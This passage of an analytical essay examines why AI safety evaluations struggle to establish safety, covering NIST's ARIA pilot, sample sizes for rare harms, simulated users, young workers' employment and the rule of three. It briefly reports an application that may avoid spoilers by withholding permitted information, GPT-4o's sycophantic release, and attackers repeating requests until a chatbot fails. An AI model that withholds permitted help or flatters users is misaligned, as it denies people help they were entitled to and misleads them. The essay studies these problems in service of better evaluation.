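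The spoiler application, by contrast, scored better on the script than in the field. Field testers reported no spoilers but rated the application only at the midpoint of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. An application that avoided spoilers by saying very little would produce this pattern. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a failure, but its field questionnaire mentioned only spoilers that the application gave away.

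The scripted test was harsher than the field test on one application and more lenient on another. Evaluators therefore can't just run the cheaper scripted test and adjust every score in the same direction. They need some realistic testing to find out which way a given script is wrong.

Using the highest of the three scores as the overall score makes this worse. The rule is cautious, because good results at one level cannot offset bad results at another. But the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the least realistic test, and the field testers could not have lowered it however satisfied they were. The average of the three scores is 4.16.

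Annotation took a lot of work even at this scale. Seven annotators made 1,582 sets of judgments on 508 dialogues. In 111 of 741 cases (15%), they could not tell whether an application had broken its rules on what to reveal or withhold. In the rest, they found a violation 29% of the time. That rate was 18% in a smaller set that NIST labels "calibrated", the usual term for bringing raters to a common standard. If the two sets contain similar dialogues, calibrating the annotators lowered the measured violation rate by more than a third.

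Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the applications, because their method cannot yet express uncertainty, and they list formal validation of the index as future work. NIST matched its questions to the concept it wanted to measure, validity, only after the testing was over. The report defines validity as how well an application's output met the requirements for its intended use. By Leveson's distinction, this is closer to reliability than to safety.

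NIST also did not intend the results to support safety claims. The plan forbade participants from advertising their involvement or using it to claim a level of performance. Reva Schwartz, who led the programme, told AFCEA's *On Point* that ARIA was a research programme and was not designed for oversight or certification.

### What followed the pilot

NIST launched ARIA on 28 May 2024 and published the report on 13 November 2025, almost 18 months later and about a year after the public red teaming. Schwartz had expected the evaluations to continue in spring 2025 with more risks and more stand-ins. But in June 2026, NIST's web page for the programme's documents, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the pilot.

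NIST has since turned to helping other organisations run their own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, sets out four stages for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own aims. In September, NIST added a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, but neither document reports a second round of results.

The pilot shows that a public body can run capability tests and a small user study on the same applications and combine the results. A second round should be quicker, because the scenarios, questionnaires and software now exist. But Greenberg and colleagues warn that such work may need "substantial upfront investment" in specialised labour and infrastructure, and anyone who uses a manual to do it has to bear that cost. Nineteen field testers are also far too few to measure any harm that affects a small share of users.

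### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 0.1% of people suffer some harm when they use an ordinary search engine, and an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot doubles this to 0.2%. The evaluator randomly assigns people to one or the other and compares the two groups. By convention, the study should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level) and at least an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (its power). The number of people in each group is approximately

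n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the term in square brackets is 0.002995 and the squared difference is 0.000001. The result is about 23,500 people in each group, or 47,000 in all.

The rarity of the harm drives this number, as the same calculation for other doublings shows.

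| Rise in harm | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| From 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| From 0.01% to 0.02% | about 235,000 |

The Oxford experiment with medical chatbots had about 325 people in each group. That was enough to study poor decisions, which were very common. But if a harm affected 0.2% of chatbot users, a group of that size would contain no cases slightly more than half the time.

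The Oxford team paid each participant £2.25. At that rate, paying the 47,000 people would cost about £106,000, before staff, software or analysis. But the Oxford participants only completed a short session about an imaginary illness. If the harm took a month of real use to appear and each person had to be paid £50, the payments alone would come to £2.35 million for one harm, one chatbot and one comparison. A large developer could afford that occasionally, but not for the thousands of combinations of uses, users and harms that full coverage would require.

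### A laboratory trial and experiments on persuasion

Evaluators can reduce the number of participants they need by studying a step on the way to the harm instead of the harm itself, which is the only option when the harm is someone making a biological weapon. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology, a question that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about weapons had left open. The trial had 153 participants, and the interval around its result was too wide to settle the question.

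If the trial had two equal groups of about 76 people, the sample-size formula gives the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting. If half of the people without a model completed a task, roughly 72% of those with a model would have to complete it. If only 5% completed a harder task without a model, the rate with a model would have to reach about 20%. The trial would probably miss an increase from 5% to 10%, although a doubling would matter greatly to anyone assessing the risk of an attack.

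Recruiting several thousand novices would solve the statistical problem, but each would need bench space, materials and supervision. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much later models help. The trial is still useful because it measures what people can do in a laboratory, which no set of biology questions can. Its result can rule out very large effects but cannot support a claim that the models give novices no meaningful help.

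Persuasion is much easier to study on a large scale. A participant can state an opinion, talk to a person or a machine, and state the opinion again, with no laboratory and no long training. Everyone also contributes a measurement, whereas in a study of a rare harm nearly everyone contributes a zero. When the outcome is a score on a scale, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

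where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. Even a small effect of d = 0.1 needs only about 1,570 people in each group.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran large experiments of this kind in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for donations. The donation result is stronger evidence than a change of opinion on a form because it measures what people did. But persuasion is not harmful in itself. To estimate a rate of fraud or manipulation from these results, an evaluator would still need to know who uses the ability, on whom and for what.

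Both studies belong to the human interaction layer, but their costs differ because they measure different outcomes. Large, precise experiments are affordable when the outcome is quick to measure, safe to produce, and present to some degree in most participants, but few of the most serious harms meet those conditions.

### When the model changes before the results arrive

Human studies also have to keep up with new models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time a model spent at the top was about seven weeks. At that pace, a six-month study begun on the day of a model's release would produce results after the lead had changed three or four times. ARIA's pilot took about 76 weeks from launch to report, almost eleven times the median.

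This comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Businesses may keep a model in their products long after it loses first place. Some findings also apply to later models. People will probably still leave out symptoms when they talk to a new release, as the Oxford participants did, even if the chatbot handles the omissions better. Specific figures, such as the share of users who choose the right course of action, go out of date first.

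Evaluators could shorten the delay by recruiting a standing panel of participants, getting ethical approval in advance for a series of studies, and repeating the same protocol on each new model. Each evaluation would then take weeks instead of the months needed for a new study. Panel members would become more practised than ordinary users, so the evaluators would have to replace some of them regularly.

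Even a fast study can finish too late to inform the decision it was meant for. A developer who wants the results before launch has to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs, which is one reason to look for faster methods.

### Reusing tests and converting outputs

The cheapest test is one that somebody else has already built. If a test costs F to design and v each time an evaluator runs it, the average cost over k runs is

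F / k + v.

Suppose a benchmark and a field study each cost £50,000 to design, and evaluators use each one 100 times. If the benchmark costs £500 to run, it averages £1,000 per evaluation. The field study averages £40,500 if participants and annotators cost £40,000 in every round. Reuse makes benchmarks very cheap but leaves studies of people expensive, so it tends to push evaluators further towards the capability layer.

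Reuse can still save design work in a human study. NIST gave field testers the same questionnaire in all three scenarios and changed only the words that described the task. Weidinger and colleagues recommend first checking where a test came from and how its original setting differs from the new one, and they prefer to treat old tests as templates for new ones. That advice is sensible because some bias tests have drifted far from their original subject, but following it takes expert time, which offsets some of the work saved.

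Published tests also become less reliable over time. Greenberg and colleagues explain that this can happen because the test questions were in a model's training data, or because developers work towards the score until it no longer reflects what it was meant to measure. NIST printed its scripted prompts in the report, so a later developer could easily prepare an application for them. Realistic tests are expensive partly because people produce new material every time, but this also makes them hard to game, since developers can't train an application on future field testers' conversations.

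Evaluators can transcribe audio or caption images, then apply existing text tests. This should work well for harms that the text preserves. Spoken instructions for making a poison are as dangerous in a transcript as in the recording, but a transcript doesn't capture an imitated voice. Evaluators can also split a video into still images, but this removes the sound and movement.

Captioning errors can also make an unbiased image generator look biased. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women, and the captioning program labels one woman in five as a man but labels every man correctly. The captions would then show 60% men and 40% women. A developer who corrected for this apparent bias would make the generator draw too many women. To catch the error, people have to check a few hundred of the pictures. This costs far less than having them check every picture, and it should be part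 of the method.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a model that plays a person talking to the system under test. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight and can play someone in distress without anyone suffering. Weidinger and colleagues judged in 2023 that simulated participants were "in their infancy" and too unreliable to inform decisions about AI development. The Oxford team's simulated patients predicted the behaviour of real patients poorly, which supports that judgment for the models of 2024.

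ARIA's scripted prompts are a very simple kind of simulated user that cannot react to the chatbot's answers, and they gave misleading results in both directions. A model that responds to what the chatbot writes should do better. But if it comes from the same family of models as the chatbot, the two may share blind spots, a danger that Weidinger and colleagues point out for any use of models as evaluators. Their warning about updates also applies, because other researchers may be unable to repeat the study if a company changes the model behind the simulated user.

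Simulation can also support a study with people without replacing it. Suppose that evaluators run a human study and simulate each participant as well, and that the real and simulated outcomes have a correlation of ρ. By using a very large number of simulations to adjust the human results, they can reduce the number of people they need to approximately

n × (1 − ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.3, the 23,500 people needed in each group would fall only to about 21,400. With a correlation of 0.9, about 4,500 would be enough. A poor simulator reduces the required sample only slightly, but it does not bias the estimate, which still relies on data from real people. A correlation of 0.9 is implausible for a rare harm, because the simulator would have to predict which few people in a thousand will suffer it.

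Simulated users are therefore more useful for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. If a simulated customer with a nut allergy receives a recipe with almonds, the fault is real, and the developer can fix it without knowing how many real customers it would have affected. A thousand simulated conversations without such a recipe are much weaker evidence that the fault is rare, because real customers may mention their allergy late, vaguely or not at all.

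### Analysing real conversations

A company that already has users can study what they use its system for without having analysts read their messages. To protect privacy, it can have a model summarise each conversation without names or other identifying details, group the summaries by subject, and show analysts only the groups that contain many conversations.

Few methods answer questions about use better than this one. OpenAI could have used it to learn how many people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, a change that its release tests did not reflect. The method also covers languages and uses that nobody thought to include in a study.

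However, the privacy protection can hide rare harms. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, they will miss a harm that occurs once in a million conversations even in a collection of 100 million, where it appears only about 100 times. Lowering the threshold would reveal rarer harms but make it easier to recognise the people involved. Summaries may also leave out the detail that made an answer dangerous, such as a wrong dose.

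Even a full transcript covers only the conversation, so an evaluator can see that a chatbot recommended an unsafe meal but not whether anyone ate it. For this reason, ARIA's field testers answered questions afterwards, and a company could send a short survey to a sample of consenting users. However, users who respond may differ from those who don't, and someone hospitalised after following the advice is unlikely to respond.

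Monitoring becomes much more powerful when a company combines it with a staged release, in which only some users receive a new version at first. If the company chooses those users at random, the release becomes an experiment. Studying 47,000 people would strain an academic budget, but that is less than 0.01% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in 2025.

The company would still need an automated judge to recognise the harm in logs at this scale. With the error rates from the earlier example (90% sensitivity and 99% specificity) and one conversation per user, a rise in harm from 0.1% to 0.2% would increase the share of flagged conversations from 1.09% to 1.18%. By the same sample-size formula, detecting that difference takes about 222,000 users in each group, more than nine times as many as with perfect labels. The two groups together are still under 0.1% of ChatGPT's users. The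 test would also be an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part in a study of harm, which a university's ethics committee would be unlikely to approve without safeguards.

The cost of an evaluation thus depends heavily on who runs it. An outside team can study common failures in a single product with a few hundred people and a modest budget, as the Oxford researchers did. For rare harms, which require many more participants, the company that runs the service has a huge advantage because it can study its existing users. But it can do this only after it begins releasing the system, so some users will experience the harm before anyone can measure it. A small first release limits how many do, provided the company waits for the results before giving everyone the new version. If it does not wait, it also loses its comparison group of users without the new version.

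## Whether effects on society can be traced to a system

A comparison group is harder still to find when the effect is on a whole society, because people who never use a system share an economy and a press with those who do. If most students ask the same few models for essay ideas, for example, each essay may improve while the essays as a whole become more alike. Other effects are too small to notice in any one person but add up over millions. Weidinger and colleagues place such effects in the systemic impact layer, which they leave mainly to governments and other outside bodies. They concede that societies are noisy and idiosyncratic, and that a system's direct impact may not be known until people use it. NIST's ARIA pilot had no test for this layer. The premises about measurement, coverage and cost are therefore hardest to meet here.

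### Pilots, assessments and forecasts

The most direct way to trace effects to a system is to try it on a small scale, through a pilot or a staged release, and see what changes. The result applies only to that setting, and the effect may disappear or reverse once everyone has the system.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs and employers offer 100 interviews, so each applicant has a 10% chance. A pilot gives 100 of them a chatbot that doubles their chance relative to everyone else's. The 100 users then have an 18.2% chance each and the other 900 have 9.1%. Its evaluators would report that the chatbot doubles people's chances. If all 1,000 applicants used it, their letters would be more polished, but each would be back at 10%. Part of the benefit measured in the pilot came from lowering the chances of the people without the chatbot, whom the evaluators treated as an unaffected comparison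 group.

An impact assessment is a structured inquiry, usually done before a system's release, into who might gain or lose from it. Assessors interview the people concerned, look at comparable technologies and rank the likely consequences. In a hospital, they might discover that nurses would have to explain a diagnostic assistant's advice to patients, work nobody had planned for. Impact assessments are a good way to identify which effects to monitor, but they give weak evidence about causes because assessors are reasoning from other technologies and people's expectations.

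Forecasts of the effect on jobs often start from an exposure score, which rates how easily language models could automate an occupation's tasks. The score leaves out whether employers will buy a model and whether cheaper work will attract more customers. A simulation can include these responses, but the modeller has to assume how they work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. When AI workers cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment peaks at 9.1 percentage points above its level without AI. The difference falls to 2.9 points midway through the simulation, as dismissed workers find new jobs and firms expand, then rises to 4.5 points by the end. An evaluator who measured only at the midpoint would find less than a third of the peak increase.

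The simulated effect of AI on employment depends on rules as well as timing. AI leaves about 12 people out of work in the basic version of this simulation and 5 in a version that bans dismissals. The headline estimate is that unemployment rises by 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 4.6. This interval reflects only chance differences between runs and does not account for the possibility that real employers might behave differently from simulated ones.

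### Collingridge's dilemma

Evaluators could avoid much of this guesswork by waiting for real data. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the drawback of waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time they know, firms and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

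Generative AI fits this pattern only partly. The software stays easy to change. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within three days of releasing it. But the ways people have adapted to the software are hard to reverse. An employer who stopped hiring trainees three years ago has no staff with three years' experience to promote, and withdrawing the model would not change that. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later. For AI, this favours slow, staged releases and early indicators, even crude ones.

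### The gap in young workers' employment

Young people's jobs are the best-studied example. People often conflate three questions about them: whether employment fell, whether AI caused the fall, and whether a particular system contributed. The OECD's *AI Automation Shrinks Entry-Level Job Market for US College Graduates* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, presents the decline as a direct harm from AI use. The monitor's contents are not the OECD's official view, and more than a year later, economists were still debating whether AI had caused the fall.

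*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the main evidence that employment fell. The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and kept only firms that appeared throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score and measured the change in employment since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

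For people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, their employment would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall is

(1.10 − 0.89) / 1.10 = 0.19,

or 19%. It was 15% in July 2025. This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Employment in the whole age group fell by about 2%, and the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed work, with no sign of extra dismissals. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

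Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the gap while holding some of those differences constant. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

| Held constant | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
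| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates, which economists at Google had blamed according to Fortune (2026), makes almost no difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. The larger figure is better if language models mainly replace the kind of knowledge people learn on a degree course, because education is then part of how AI affects jobs. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

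The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the latter figure was within the survey's margin of error. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. So the fall occurred at the firms in the sample, and very probably in office work more widely, but its size across the economy is uncertain.

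### Remote work as a rival explanation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies have confused the effects of AI with those of remote work. Remote work makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced people. It also affects much the same occupations as AI. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both and electricians near the bottom, and the two exposure measures have a correlation of 0.77.

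Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. High exposure to either AI or remote work, considered separately, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

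Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a lower share of young people among new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payroll data. They also found the gap in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

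The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring is evidence against AI being the only cause. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. He suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into a form that machines could process, which made them easier to hand to AI later. If so, the two causes interact, and there may be no single way to divide the decline between them. Suppose junior hiring would fall by 2% from remote work alone, by 3% from AI alone and by 9% from both. Removing AI would prevent 7 points of the fall and removing remote work would prevent 6, which adds up to 13 points, more than the total fall of 9.

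Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to look for a sudden rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployment. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work.

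This is compatible with the payroll results, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and took a job in a shop is not unemployed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured each college subject's exposure from the occupations its graduates usually enter. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates of the most exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The household survey also samples too few young people in particular occupations to give clear results, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found when they tried to repeat their analysis with it.

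NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over the two years after adopting it. AI may not have caused the increase, since firms that are already growing can afford more software and more trainees. As with the job applicants in the pilot, a firm may also grow by taking customers from rivals, who then hire fewer people.

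AI has probably contributed to the decline. The decline continued after interest rates had peaked, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. How much AI contributed is still unknown almost four years after the launch of ChatGPT, which is consistent with Collingridge's argument that a technology's social effects are hard to predict early in its life.

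### From AI in general to one model

These studies do not distinguish one company's model from another's. An exposure score describes what language models in general can do, so it would be the same whether an employer had bought Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from a single system, Anthropic's figures on the tasks people bring to Claude, to identify the occupations where AI mostly automates work. They also found that employment of exposed young workers fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19% in the most exposed occupations. This doesn't show that Claude caused the decline, because people in those states and occupations probably use other models heavily too.

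The estimates are also too imprecise to divide among models. If AI caused the whole 17.9-point gap and one model accounted for a fifth of all use, that model's proportional share would be 3.6 points, the same size as the standard error on the entire estimate. With education held constant, the share would be 1.8 points and the standard error 5.3. Data on who uses which model would help, but if the same kinds of firm buy all the leading models, the models' effects would still be hard to separate.

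Even with perfect data, it would be unclear what counts as the effect of one system. Three companies might offer equally good models that together reduce junior hiring by 6%. If one company withdrew its model, its customers would switch to the other two and the reduction would still be 6%. Each company could therefore truthfully claim that its own model makes no difference, although the three together do. Dividing the effect in proportion to market share would attribute 2 percentage points to each company if their shares were equal. This may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it does not describe what would happen if one model disappeared. A model that can do something its rivals cannot does have an effect of its own until they catch up.

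Effects on society were easiest to trace to a system when ChatGPT was new and had few widely used rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online labour platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Researchers can reasonably connect those declines to one product, but a similar study today could at most connect a decline to the generative AI market as a whole.

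Researchers can also trace an effect to a system in a small setting that someone controls. A hospital that introduces an assistant on randomly chosen wards can compare patients' waiting times there with those on other wards, provided staff on the other wards do not use a different chatbot on their phones. A developer could offer a new agent to randomly chosen firms six months early, but if the remaining firms used a rival's agent in the meantime, the experiment would measure only the difference between the two products.

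A developer can claim very little about its model's effect on the national job market. It can report how many people use the model and for which tasks. It could also state that nobody has traced any job losses to the model. That would be true of every model on the market, and it would provide almost no evidence of safety, because current methods could not have traced such losses if they had occurred.

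### Monitoring without attribution

Defenders of the systemic layer can reply that nobody needs to trace an effect to a product before acting on it. A city can limit traffic to reduce air pollution without finding out which car caused which child's asthma. Public bodies can likewise track employment, trust in the news or electricity demand across the whole market and respond with taxes, training or rules that apply to every developer. Governments already hold much of the necessary data, and no single company could collect it.

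This reply works for policy, but policymakers still need to know whether AI is the cause. Lambert and Schindler note that better management of junior staff could reverse much of the decline if remote work is the main cause, but a decline due to AI would call for more drastic measures. Developers could help settle this by sharing usage figures that researchers can match to employment records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare firms that had adopted AI with those that had not, because ADP's data does not identify the firms.

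The comparison with traffic also works in another way, since each car has its own measurable exhaust. Reuel and colleagues follow an earlier classification that separates properties of a model, such as its energy use and carbon emissions, from effects that depend on how society uses it, such as those on labour and inequality. A developer can calculate its model's emissions directly:

emissions = (training energy + number of answers × energy per answer) × carbon intensity of the electricity.

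Suppose a model uses 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity in training and another 50 in its first year to give 100 billion answers, at half a watt-hour each. If the electricity produces 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, training and the first year of use emit 40,000 tonnes. Calculating this figure doesn't require a comparison with a world without the model. But the figure is only a proxy for environmental damage, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend checking such proxies against local studies. For example, a data centre that draws cooling water from a river in a dry region may do harm that a count of kilowatt-hours would miss.

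### Whether "safe" is the right word

Most effects on society have no agreed standard of safety. Leveson defines accidents as both unplanned and unacceptable, but an employer may buy an AI system in order to hire fewer people. Whether that loss of jobs is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to young applicants, older colleagues, shareholders and customers who pay less. A more accurate study would help people make that judgment, but they would still have to decide how to weigh those interests.

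A finding about jobs, inequality or public trust is therefore better stated as a quantity for a particular group and period, such as the 19% shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 by June 2026, with its likely causes and their uncertainty. "Safe" is the wrong word for such a finding. It fits better where a limit already exists and someone can measure how close a system comes to it. If hydrologists have established how much water a river can lose without damage, a developer whose data centre takes less than its allotted share can reasonably call that use safe for the river that year.

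## What test results can and cannot establish

A water company can meter how much water a data centre uses, but evaluators have to use the conversations they have already examined to infer how often a chatbot will harm people next month. The fifth premise is that such inferences can support a safety claim. This premise could be false even if every measurement were valid and affordable, because the claim covers conversations that nobody has tested.

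### No failures in n trials

Suppose an evaluator checks n conversations and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, and the conversations are independent of one another, the probability of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the evaluator sets this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

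p ≈ 3 / n.

A surgeon who has done a new operation 30 times without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 10%. The 95% means that if the risk were above that limit, 30 operations without a death would occur at most one time in twenty, not that the operation has a 95% chance of being safe. Statisticians call this way of estimating the limit the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

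Showing that a chatbot gives harmful answers in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 test conversations with no harmful answers. If each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026 had one conversation a week, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still produce 12,000 failures every week. To show that the rate is below one failure a week, the evaluator would need 3.6 billion test conversations without a failure, which equals three weeks of the service's entire traffic.

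The requirement grows if the test finds any failures.

| Failures found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 1,051,000 |

A result also depends on the accuracy of the judge that checked the answers. An automated judge that catches 90% of harmful answers makes 300,000 trials equivalent to 270,000, which raises the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers to 1 in 90,000. If the same judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, people have to read about 3,000 false alarms before they can report that the test found no harmful answers.

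Evaluators can also be too pessimistic. Suppose they test for ten harms separately, with 300,000 clean trials each. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 100,000 for each harm, and adding the ten limits gives 1 in 10,000 for all the harms together. But the chance that all ten tests come out clean depends on the sum of the ten rates, so the 95% limit on that sum is still 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities from the rule of three.

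### The same arithmetic in aircraft software

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, because some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

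Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no relevant beliefs, then

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours give an even chance that the next thousand will be clean. Likewise, 300,000 clean conversations give an even chance that the next 300,000 will be clean. A service with 1.2 billion conversations a week handles 300,000 in about two and a half minutes.

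*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that observers should use what they already know, which is usually something, because it is better to be candid than conservative. A developer might cite its earlier models as prior knowledge. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). If five models met a standard, the sixth would have a probability of 6/7, or 86%, of meeting it, provided it resembled the other five. A 14% chance of failure is far too high if the possible harm is severe.

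One advantage of testing chatbots over flight computers is that a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. They acknowledged that testers can establish very high reliability for a slow system if they can test it much faster than it operates. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli noted often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulated environment and the procedure for recognising failures. AI evaluators have the same doubts about simulated users and automated judges.

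Testing can still support some reliability claims, and Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that they set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Three thousand trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, which may be good enough for a tool that suggests recipe titles.

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that testers recognise every failure. Trials can easily fail to be independent. For example, if a program produces 300,000 test questions by changing names and places in 300 templates, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the evaluator has only 300 independent trials. The limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000.

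### When real use differs from the test

The resemblance to real use is harder to secure. Suppose that 300 of the 300,000 test conversations, or 0.1%, come from people in acute distress, but that such people account for 10% of real conversations. If all the tests are clean, the rule of three limits the failure rate among distressed people only to 1 in 100. The rate across all real use could then be 10% of that, or 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit the test appeared to establish. In general,

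limit in real use = (3 / n) × (share of real use / share of test),

where the shares are those of whichever group the test underrepresents most. If the test leaves a group out altogether, it sets no limit at all on failures in that group.

An average test result can also hide a danger to particular people. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow. A customer in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip, so the average result is of very little use for judging that customer's risk.

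Evaluators can correct for the difference between test conditions and actual use if they know what share of use each kind of task makes up. Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers had built representative tests under realistic industrial conditions, and that later operation had confirmed their predictions. They also warn that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A general-purpose chatbot's environment is even less stable because people keep finding new uses for it.

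### When users look for failures

A random sample of ordinary conversations is a particularly poor guide to what attackers can do. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 100,000, an attacker who runs a script 10,000 times has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred such attackers are almost certain to succeed at least once between them. Attackers will probably do better than these odds, because they can see which requests came close and adjust the next one. If they publish a wording that works, the number of failures then depends on how many people copy it, which no earlier sample could have predicted.

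Red teaming is a better test of this danger, but the rule of three does not apply to its results, because ten thousand attempts by the same twenty people are not independent trials. Those people may all have overlooked the same trick. If they fail to break the system, the developer has useful evidence about attackers with similar skills and time, but much weaker evidence about more determined ones.

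### When the system changes

Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the model or its filters and testing again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be much worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by it. Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts after every change. Evidence from the old version still carries some weight if the change is small and engineers understand its effects. But the sycophantic version of GPT-4o came from several changes that had each looked beneficial.

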